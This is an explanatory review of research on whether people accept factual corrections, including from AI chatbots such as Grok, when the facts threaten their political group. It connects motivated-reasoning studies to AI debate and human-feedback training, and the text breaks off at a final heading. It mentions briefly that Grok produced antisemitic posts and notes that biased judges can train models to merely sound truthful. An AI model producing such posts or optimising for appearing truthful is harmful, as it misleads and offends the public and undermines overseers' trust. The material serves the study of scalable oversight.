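# Will people accept factual corrections from AI when the facts threaten their group?

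## What the question means and how an answer is measured

A correction is a message telling someone that a claim they believe or have just seen is false, or that a claim they doubt is true. Newspapers and professional fact-checkers have long issued corrections, and AI chatbots now do so in large numbers. Between February and September 2025, users of the social network X sent two chatbots more than 1.5 million requests to check something, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Some of the facts at issue are identity-threatening, meaning that a member of a group finds them awkward to accept because the group has a reputation for denying them. Researchers disagree about how people respond to such facts. The disagreement matters for AI because chatbots deliver corrections to the public and because developers rely on people's verdicts to train and supervise AI systems.

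In June 2025 an anonymous far-right account on X posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Andrei (2025) reported on the news site ZME Science that someone then asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly", and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that this was correct. A Republican who had enjoyed the post would have found the answer below it unwelcome. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* reported that Musk, whose company makes Grok, dismissed the answer.

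A single rejection of this kind is hard to interpret. Someone who rejects the answer may be protecting their standing among friends who would hate it. They may also have good reason to doubt Grok, which was producing antisemitic posts within weeks.

The case raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether members of the public accept a correction from an AI system when it goes against their group. They are not paid to get it right, and they can scroll past it. The second is whether a person whose job is to judge arguments made by AI systems can recognise the right argument when it offends their group. Such a judge reads at length, often hears both sides, and may be scored for accuracy. A judge's mistakes can also have wider effects, because they can end up in the AI system's training.

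### Group, belief and bias

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach as well as by the evidence. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in a group. Cultural cognition is a broader theory that people judge disputed facts, and the experts who vouch for them, by how well these fit the values of their cultural group. A claim or messenger is congruent if it favours the person's own side and incongruent if it favours the other. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) applies these terms to chatbots with a political leaning, and checks how far participants thought each bot was from their own politics.

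A prior belief is what a person thought about a question before seeing the correction or argument. It need not involve a group. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, presented Americans with false claims, including one that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. A person could believe this firmly and give it up without losing any friends. They might still be slow to do so because of confirmation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define as a general inclination to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

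The distinction matters most for experiments on AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, for example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. Such a belief may or may not be tied to a group, so a judge's difficulty giving it up is not by itself evidence of a threat to identity.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Developers cannot write down a complete rule for what makes an answer good, so they collect human judgments and train models on those. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The first model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of a person, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. Michael, Mahdi and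 colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people who score cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method trains models merely to sound truthful. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in this signal. Systematic errors point in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over thousands of verdicts as many random errors do. If judges from one party keep marking down true statements that embarrass the party, the reward model learns their bias.

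The problem gets worse when a model has more knowledge than the people who score it. Methods that let people or weaker models supervise such a model are called scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one such method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks one. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point alone, but can weigh both. Each system wins only if the other loses, so training on the verdicts rewards whatever persuades the judge. Whether that is also the truth depends on assumptions about the judge. To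 save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the verdicts and letting it decide most debates, which would spread any bias in the human verdicts to debates that no human had read.

In Rahman and colleagues' design, a judge assesses a contested claim, such as their example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge first records a verdict, true or false, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Debater A then argues for one verdict, with citations, and debater B argues for the other. The round ends with the judge's turn, in which the judge may question either debater, point to a problem or ask for a clarification. After three rounds, the judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written justification.

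Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters as well as AI ones, let the judge decide when to stop and kept score by a formula:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally assigns to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers at the first opportunity scores about −0.15 with 90% on the right answer and about −3.3 with 90% on the wrong one. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting exactly what they believe, so answering out of loyalty to a group lowers their score, a penalty that doesn't exist on X.

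Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. A round has fewer moves than in debate. The consultant makes its case and the judge asks questions, which the consultant answers in the next round. No opponent points out what the consultant left out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) runs each consultancy once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of training from human feedback.

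Under the post on X, a single AI system gave the answer it had arrived at. This doesn't quite match either arrangement and is closer to what Recchia and colleagues, following earlier work, call open consultancy, in which the system chooses which side to argue. The risk for the judge is then different, because a system that is usually right encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept an AI correction and group loyalty may make them less likely to, so the acceptance rate could be moderate even if both effects are large.

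### What experiments count as acceptance

The simplest measure is belief. Participants rate how true a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and the experimenter checks whether their ratings move towards the facts. Other measures cover trust, meaning how reliable participants find the messenger, or sharing, meaning whether they would pass the claim on. These measures can give different results. A person may think poorly of a chatbot and still change their belief in the claim, or believe the correction privately but decline to post it where friends will see.

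Measuring only belief in false claims can mislead, because a warning that makes people doubt everything lowers belief in true claims as well as false ones. Wack and Warren therefore separate incorrect acceptance (believing an inaccurate post) from incorrect rejection (doubting an accurate one). In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend showing participants both true and false items and calculating discernment, the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. If a warning lowers the average for false items from 50 to 40 and for true items from 80 to 70, discernment stays at 30, and people are more sceptical but no better at telling truth from falsehood. Guay and colleagues also recommend examining the two averages separately, because different changes in them can produce the same discernment.

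Studies with judges usually measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) disputes its use for comparing debate with consultancy. If a judge believes a truthful consultant 80% of the time and a lying one 60% of the time, the judge is right in 80% of honest sessions and 40% of dishonest ones, so accuracy over equal numbers of each is 60%. The paper argues that the important quantity for training is how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying, which in this example is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Neither measure shows the effect of group threat unless the experimenter calculates it separately for questions where the right answer favours the judge's group and questions where it favours the other side. For example, a judge who is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 50% of the time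 on the second averages 70% over equal numbers of each.

All of these measures need a control group, people who answer the same questions without seeing the correction. Asking the same people before and after a correction isn't enough, because ratings can change without one. Someone who rates a false claim 6 out of 10 today may rate it 7 in three weeks for no particular reason. If they saw a correction in between, the change looks like backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it was meant to weaken. Extreme first answers also tend to move towards the average when people answer again. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warn that psychologists often mistake this movement for a real effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore had two groups rate the same claims twice, three weeks apart, and showed corrections to only one group. Both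 groups are subject to these changes, so a difference in how far their ratings move is better evidence that the correction had an effect.

### Four possible results

Suppose an experimenter asks people how strongly they believe a false claim that flatters one party, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). In this invented example, a correction lowers the average rating by ten points among people with no group at stake. Members of the party who don't see the correction average 70. If those who see it average 60, the correction had its full effect. An average of 67 means a weakened effect, 70 means no effect, and 74 means the correction backfired.

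If people protect their group, we would expect 70 or 74, or perhaps 67 among those only loosely attached to the party. *Nudges in a post-truth world*, a 2017 essay, gave the strong version of this account, in which people with a motive to reject the evidence may end up more entrenched than before. The essay treated this backfire effect as well documented, but in 2022 Swire-Thompson and colleagues described a consensus that it occurs only in limited circumstances.

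If the rival account is right and people accept corrections even against their own side, the party's supporters should move from 70 to 60. The two parties would not necessarily come to agree. If opponents start at 40 and also drop ten points, to 30, the gap between the sides remains 30 points. A lasting gap in belief therefore does not prove that anyone resisted the correction.

If people resist a correction because they distrust its source, the number should depend on who delivers the correction. It should be near 60 when participants trust the messenger and 67 or 70 when they don't.

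A result of 67 from a distrusted chatbot is therefore ambiguous, and changing the messenger may not resolve it. The theory of cultural cognition covers how people judge experts as well as facts, so its defenders also expect people to discount a messenger who seems at odds with their group. A better test keeps the chatbot and changes the claim. If party members also dismiss what the chatbot says about Marmite, distrust is the likelier explanation. If they accept what it says about Marmite but reject what it says about their party, that is evidence of group protection, though not conclusive, since a person can sensibly trust a chatbot about Marmite and not about politics.

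A member of the public whose belief in the false answer drops from 70 to 60 has accepted the correction as fully as anyone does. The same drop improves a judge's score under the rule of Michael and colleagues, from about −1.7 to −1.3. But 60 is still above 50, so a judge asked to pick an answer picks the false one, which then goes into the training data.

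## The case that people reject facts that threaten their group

A party member may still rate a flattering falsehood at 70 after reading a sound correction. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that this seemingly bad reasoning may make sense given the person's own interests. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) bases this argument on what a person loses by holding a belief.

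Suppose a farmer in a conservative county comes across good evidence that people are heating the planet. Accepting it won't change the temperature or climate policy, because one person's driving and voting have too little effect. But it may change how the neighbours treat the farmer. Kahan and colleagues write that when an issue has become a marker of group membership, people who give an answer their group rejects can lose their peers' trust, their reputation and even income.

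Facts about antibiotics do not threaten any political party, and someone who wrongly thinks antibiotics are useless against a bacterial infection may die of the infection. People therefore have a personal interest in accepting the evidence, and Americans are not divided on the matter. Kahan and colleagues say that very few facts become symbols of a group. They expect identity-protective cognition only on those few, such as climate change, nuclear waste and gun control, so their theory does not predict that people resist corrections in general.

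People don't have to make this calculation consciously. Kahan and colleagues describe a kind of mental self-defence that steers people away from beliefs that would cut them off from those they depend on. They consider it rational for the individual, who must choose between "crediting the best available evidence or simply being who they are". But if everyone does it, the result can be disastrous for society, because people then fail to agree on the facts they need to make policy.

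The argument gives the farmer a reason to say what the neighbours say, but the farmer need not believe it, since people can keep unpopular opinions to themselves. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that few people can pretend for years among those who know them best, so the safest way to sound loyal is to be sincere. This psychological claim is plausible but needs evidence.

The premise also matters for AI oversight. Someone reading Grok's answer on X is in the farmer's position, because they gain nothing from being accurate and their friends are watching. A judge in a debate experiment gets a better score for being right, and the judge's friends need never see the verdict. If people protect their group by deliberate calculation, they should mostly stop when they act as judges, but if they do it out of habit, they may continue. Kahan's experiments are some evidence for habit, because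 his participants answered online surveys that their neighbours would never read.

### From attitudes to identity

The idea that people are less critical of evidence they like is older than Kahan's theory, and its early form did not depend on groups. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, whichever research method it used, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading about both studies, they said their views had become more extreme.

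Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) offered a mechanism. Kunda distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can build a case for it that looks reasonable to them. If so, intelligence has a drawback, because a clever person can build a case for more things.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found that participants tended to accept arguments about gun control and affirmative action at face value when the arguments supported their views, and to spend time and effort looking for flaws when they didn't. Müller and Holzinger (2026) note in *When Truth Misleads* that the most politically sophisticated participants were the most sceptical of opposing arguments.

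These studies concern a person's own prior attitudes. Kahan's theory adds that the motive comes from the person's ties to a group. Müller and Holzinger write that, on this theory, accepting a correction is "an act of epistemic defection". To support Kahan's claim, an experiment has to show that group membership has an effect beyond that of people's prior beliefs, which the early studies could not do.

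### Who counts as an expert

Cultural cognition theory groups people using a scheme from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who classified people's ideals of society on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Kahan's team uses a questionnaire to place people on both scales. According to the theory, hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians distrust business and readily believe in the same dangers.

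In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked whether these values also affect whom people regard as an expert. They showed about 1,500 American adults the photograph and career of an invented climate scientist with excellent credentials. The only thing that varied was the excerpt participants then read, in which he either called global warming a proven danger or said the evidence was too weak to conclude that. When he warned of danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, against 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert.

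If people decide who is an expert in this way, telling them to listen to the experts won't settle the dispute, because both sides think they already do. But the experiment doesn't establish a motive. A reader convinced that warming is harmless might doubt a scientist who says otherwise because the claim contradicts what the reader already believes, just as most people would doubt a geographer who called the earth flat.

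An earlier experiment, reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), varied the speaker's values separately from the speaker's opinion. It concerned a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. American states were then arguing about whether to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. The researchers asked 1,538 adults about its risks and benefits and combined the answers into a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more concern about risk.

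One group of 254 people answered without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read a case for vaccination and a case against it, side by side, from unnamed policy experts. For people who read no arguments, the researchers estimated a score of 2.38 for a typical hierarchical individualist and 2.22 for a typical egalitarian communitarian, a gap of 0.16. Reading both arguments raised the estimates to 3.09 and 2.52, more than tripling the gap to 0.57.

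On average, the arguments made both groups more worried about the vaccine, even though the result is called "polarization." Hierarchical individualists' worry rose more than twice as much, but neither group hardened its views against the evidence. The effect is also less secure than the size of the gap suggests, because it depends on combining the two value scales. Reactions to the arguments did not differ significantly along either scale alone.

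The remaining 1,032 participants read the same two arguments, each under a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. One professor had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. Kahan and colleagues had pretested the professors on other people to check what values readers would attribute to them. They then paired the professors with the arguments at random.

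The same arguments, word for word, divided people much less when they came from unexpected speakers. When a hierarchical individualist argued against the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian argued for it, as people would expect, the estimated gap between participants in those two groups was 0.83. When the speakers swapped arguments, the gap fell to 0.16. When both speakers were equally close to the participant's values, it was 0.50. These estimates come from a statistical model that explained only 7% of the variation in people's answers.

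This experiment is also the closest of Kahan's to AI debate, since each person read two opposed arguments and then gave a view. If judges respond the same way, hearing both sides will not by itself lead judges from rival groups to agree. The experiment differs from AI debate in important ways, though, because the participants had no score to earn and no right answer to find, and the two professors never replied to each other.

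### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013, Kahan, Peters and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults to test two explanations for why people disagree about scientific evidence. One is identity-protective cognition. The other is that people simply find the evidence hard to understand, in which case those who are best with numbers should disagree least. The researchers first used word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then read about an invented experiment and said what its results showed.

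In one version, researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes and counted how many patients got better or worse. Yu and Opfer (2024) reprint the four numbers in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. The percentages in the last column come from simple division, which participants had to do themselves.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
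|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

A larger proportion of patients got better without the cream than with it, but two simple comparisons suggest the opposite. Many more users got better than got worse, 223 against 75, but this comparison leaves out the patients who went without the cream, so it can't show whether users would have got better anyway. More users than non-users got better, 223 against 107, but this comparison ignores how many more people used the cream than went without. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that either shortcut would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so their data showed that the cream worked.

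Across the whole experiment, 59% of people gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. With the skin cream, numeracy helped, as expected, and political outlook made no meaningful difference. Only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy were right, but about 75% of those in the top tenth were.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Suppose the table shows that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The shortcut suggests that bans cause crime, which many conservatives already think. But crime rose in about 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the table supports the ban.

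With this table, liberal Democrats who were good with numbers were 32 percentage points more likely to find the right answer than those who were not. Among conservative Republicans, the gap was only 3 points. When Kahan and colleagues swapped the headings so that the right answer favoured gun rights, the gap was 21 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals. The 3-point and 11-point gaps are both well within the margin of error.

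Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people accept the shortcut's answer when it is welcome, however good they are with numbers, and look harder when it is unwelcome. Only those who can compare proportions then discover that the unwelcome answer is wrong, so skilled people on opposite sides end up further apart than less skilled people do. Partisans were more likely to get the right answer when it was welcome, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy.

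This result, known as motivated numeracy, became famous because it suggests that education could make political disagreement worse. If it applied to AI oversight, choosing more capable judges would increase group bias. But the result depends on the extra 20 points, which have a margin of error of plus or minus 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4.

Unexpectedly, people were about 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer was that the ban increased crime, whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides already expected such a ban to fail. If so, prior belief had an effect as large as the partisan gap among the less numerate. Prior belief may also explain some of the partisan gap. A Democrat who thinks bans cut crime may check a table that seems to show otherwise without considering what other Democrats would say.

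### What the replications found

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman raised an early challenge in 2017, reporting that they had failed to find motivated numeracy while testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), published a reply questioning whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued more generally that testing the effect required a large sample of typical Americans, and that small convenience samples could not do it.

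In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted the attempts to reproduce the finding that numerical skill makes politically motivated reasoning worse. One independent team, in Australia, had reproduced it, six other papers had failed to, and three had reported mixed results. They placed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) in the mixed group. For that study, the researchers repeated the original experiment after filing their plan in advance. Some of them later wrote in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) that the replication found no evidence that numerical skill makes the bias worse.

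Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the same four numbers and gave each person a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

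On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the pattern leaned the other way. People in the lower half for numeracy were about 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, while those in the upper half showed almost no partisan difference. This contrast could be due to chance because there were so few people per topic, but it does not support the original claim.

The same data help separate the effect of a person's group from the effect of their prior belief. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people for their position on the topic before showing them the table. After they controlled for those answers, a match with the person's politics still added about 8 points, and a match with the person's prior belief added about 6 more. So politics seems to have an effect of its own, which is better evidence for Kahan's underlying idea than his own experiment provided. It isn't conclusive,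 because one question is a rough measure of what someone believes about a topic, and whatever it misses may show up as an effect of politics.

Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited online. Numeracy did not increase bias when they sorted participants by political identity, but it did when they sorted the same people by their prior attitude to gun control. This suggests that numerate people defend their existing opinions, whether or not a group shares them. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same interaction between numeracy and prior beliefs in a larger, more representative sample and didn't find it. Yu and Opfer's participants were also right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so there was less skill to detect.

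Other experiments mostly agree that the bias exists and that numerical skill doesn't increase it. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) found that people were more accurate when the right answer confirmed their political views, and that more numerate people were more accurate with both welcome and unwelcome answers. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), more numerate people were better at telling the results of two invented studies apart, but the data could not settle whether numeracy changed the bias itself. The bias is also not clearly limited to one party. Guay and Johnston (2022), whose work Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues re-examined, had found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals.

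The evidence therefore still supports a partisan bias in how people read evidence, of roughly 9 percentage points in the best sample, but it probably doesn't support the claim that skill with numbers makes the bias worse. More capable judges of AI systems should be more accurate on every kind of question, including those where the truth embarrasses their party, but they are likely to still be biased. A judge who is right 80% of the time when the answer is welcome might be right about 71% of the time when it isn't.

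Making the evidence easier to read may help. Yu and Opfer also showed the numbers as coloured lines, which let people compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, whether the data supported people's politics or contradicted them. In *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that ideological bias dropped significantly when they simplified the problem. But Baker and colleagues found the same bias in easy problems as in hard ones. If bias shrinks as evidence gets clearer, part of it comes from people relying on their politics when they can't work out the answer, which is a milder problem than refusing to see the answer.

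In all these experiments, participants had to say what a table shows. A person can read the table correctly and still not believe that gun bans reduce crime, because one invented study is a poor reason to change one's mind. A person can also misread it without being unwilling to accept the facts. Evidence about corrections has to come from studies in which people were told they were wrong.

### When a correction makes things worse

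The best-known study of this is *When Corrections Fail* (2010) by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students a mock news report with remarks by President George W. Bush that could suggest Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For some students, the report then described the official investigation that found no stockpiles. About a third of conservatives who did not read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of conservatives who read it.

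The comparison was with a control group, so ordinary drift in people's answers can't explain the result, but it involved only a few dozen conservatives. In a second study, a similar correction about Iraq did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, but a correction about the effect of tax cuts on government revenue did. A correction of a claim about stem cell research that liberals might like neither backfired nor worked on them. The results fit the theory of identity-protective cognition, and many writers took backfire to be the normal response to an unwelcome fact, although later, larger studies have mostly failed to find it.

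Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues suggest that the average may hide it. In three experiments with 1,217 people, they tested whether a correction is more likely to backfire when it comes from a political opponent. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, participants saw a tweet containing misinformation and rated how much they believed it, then saw a tweet correcting it and rated their belief again. The experiments differed in who appeared to have written the tweets.

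The first experiment used famous politicians such as Barack Obama and Ted Cruz. Belief in the false claim fell by an average of only 3.7 points out of 100, but it fell even when a politician from the other party corrected one from the participant's own party. The second used party figures whom few people would recognise, and belief fell by 9.3 points. The third used ordinary Twitter users, and belief fell by 5.9 points. About half of participants moved towards the truth after a correction, a quarter didn't move, and a quarter believed the false claim more than before.

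Across the three experiments, a correction from an opponent was 52% more likely to move people the wrong way. For example, if 20 in every 100 people moved the wrong way after a correction from their own side, about 30 would do so after one from an opponent. The increase was 93% in the experiment with famous politicians, but there an opponent's correction always attacked someone from the participant's own party. People may have been defending a politician they liked, whoever the critic was. The other two experiments avoid this problem because they tested every combination. In the one with ordinary users, people accepted corrections most readily from their own side, then from neutral sources, and least from opponents.

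As Nieman Lab describes the method, the study had no control group, and some of the quarter who moved the wrong way had probably just been inconsistent. Inconsistency alone should be about as common after a friendly correction as after a hostile one, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence than the total.

Reinero and colleagues also found that party had about five times as much influence on belief as the corrections did. Duke, one of the researchers, explains in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that people tend to believe what members of their own party post, and that even those who accept a correction remain far from the other side. Most of this large gap existed before anyone saw a correction, so it is a poor measure of resistance. A minority of participants did reject corrections, and this was more common when the person correcting them belonged to the other party.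 An AI system belongs to no party, so on this evidence its corrections should persuade fewer people than a fellow partisan's and more than an opponent's, unless people come to see the system as an opponent.

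## The case that people accept corrections even against their own side

If people reject facts to protect their group, corrections that embarrass a party should often backfire, as Nyhan and Reifler's correction about Iraqi weapons seemed to do. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, two American political scientists, tested how often this happens in five experiments, published together in 2019. They showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by politicians from both parties and gave some participants a correction. In one statement, the Republican Mitt Romney described the United States as using a credit card issued by the Bank of China, and the correction was that China held about 15% of American debt. In another, a Democratic congressman promised that Barack Obama would be a champion of undocumented immigrants, and the correction was that Obama had deported a great many of them.

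Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues, including Iraq's weapons, and found none that backfired. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) summarises Wood and Porter's work as one backfire in 36 tests, which is still rare.

People accepted some corrections more readily than others. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood note in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* that people's ideology affected how far corrections moved them on about 80% of the 52 issues. In a 2016 interview with Poynter, a journalism institute, Wood and Porter said that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction when they could "contradict the other team".

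These experiments count against the claim that unwelcome facts usually entrench people, but not against a milder bias. Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) that it was a mistake to expect motivated reasoning to cause backfire. In Little's view, people who want to reach a certain conclusion will often give unwelcome evidence too little weight, but there is no general reason for them to move in the opposite direction. If Little is right, it is more useful to measure how far people move towards an unwelcome fact compared with a welcome one.

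### The death penalty experiment, repeated with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to see how people with opposite opinions respond to the same evidence. One was a new version of Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 death penalty study, which had shown every student one study on each side and so had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock recruited nearly 700 people online and randomly assigned each person two research reports. Some people read two reports that executions reduce crime, some read two that executions increase it, and the rest read inconclusive reports or a mixture.

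People who read two reports supporting the idea that the death penalty is a deterrent believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports against it. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The reports also did not generally push people's answers further apart, as they would have if each side had used the evidence to strengthen its own view.

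Another experiment took place in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, with 2,122 people chosen to represent the country. Some saw graphs suggesting that gun laws don't prevent deaths. Among people who had favoured stricter laws, these graphs lowered support for them by about eight percentage points. The effect on people who already opposed stricter laws was smaller and could have been due to chance. Graphs suggesting that gun laws do work changed hardly anyone's mind on either side, perhaps because the national argument was so heated that most people had already heard the evidence.

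In the third experiment, nearly 1,200 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher wage who watched two videos against it wanted a minimum about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video on each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour wanted a minimum about 60 cents higher, though that estimate is less certain.

Across the three experiments, 23 of Guess and Coppock's 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. But averages can hide a minority who move away from the evidence. If eight people in ten move five points towards it and the other two move five points away, the average still moves three points towards it. Guess and Coppock say they cannot rule out that some people moved away. As a partial check, they looked at whether the evidence made people's answers more spread out, which such a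 minority would tend to cause. They found no consistent increase in the experiments on guns and the death penalty. They found some increase in the wage experiment, but that could also mean that everyone moved the same way and some moved further. So Reinero and colleagues could still be right that some people move away from the truth.

### Persuasion in parallel

Generalizing from these results, Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people from rival groups see the same information, they change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, so the gap between the groups stays about the same.

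Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want a higher minimum wage. An article in favour raises support by five points in both parties, to 85% and 45%. An article against it lowers support to 75% and 35%. The gap between the parties stays at 40 points whichever article people read. If unwelcome arguments backfired, the article in favour would lower Republican support to 35%, and the gap would grow to 50 points.

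The gap would also grow to 50 points if Democrats read only the article in favour and Republicans read only the article against, even though both groups would be responding normally to what they read. So a widening gap between the parties is weak evidence that anyone is resisting the facts. Coppock suspects that the parties disagree mainly because their members see different information and follow different leaders.

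Coppock opens with an experiment using an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, calling for a flat tax, under which everyone above a certain income pays the same rate. Among people recruited online, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. In a second sample, of people who work in and around politics in Washington, the increases were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the increase for Democrats could be due to chance.

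Both parties moved towards the article's position, but Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Republicans already liked the flat tax more, so the article widened the gap between the parties. Coppock regards such differences as mild. The political scientist John Sides, another participant in the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, asked whether motivated reasoning might explain cases in which one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The article also identified its author as a Republican, which may have made Democrats warier and Republicans more receptive.

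Coppock's theory does not cover that second kind of message, which he calls group cues. These show which groups support a position without giving reasons for it. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats usually like it less. In the same discussion, Sides and Eunji Kim objected that most political messages contain such cues, so a theory that leaves them out may describe only a small part of politics. AI corrections can contain them too. Grok's statement about political violence was a factual claim, but readers could also tell from it which side would be pleased.

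### How long the change lasts

According to Coppock, ten days after people read a persuasive message, its average effect is a third to a half of its original size. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank by the tenth day but did not shrink further. Among the online participants, the article on the flat tax kept 80% of its effect on Republicans and 58% of its effect on Democrats after ten days.

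The effects of corrections can also last for weeks. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, they tested 22 statements, two of which were used in all four countries: that salt water kills the virus that causes COVID-19, and that the planet is cooling. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to the claims had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, and they varied little between countries.

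These trials are good evidence that corrections work outside the United States. They are weaker evidence about group loyalty, because a belief about salt water probably doesn't affect anyone's standing with their friends.

The fading of a correction's effect matters more for the public than for AI oversight. A judge gives a verdict soon after reading the arguments, so what the judge believes a month later doesn't affect the training data. But someone who reads one AI correction and then spends a month among people who repeat the false claim may believe it again.

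### Warnings from fact-checkers whom people distrust

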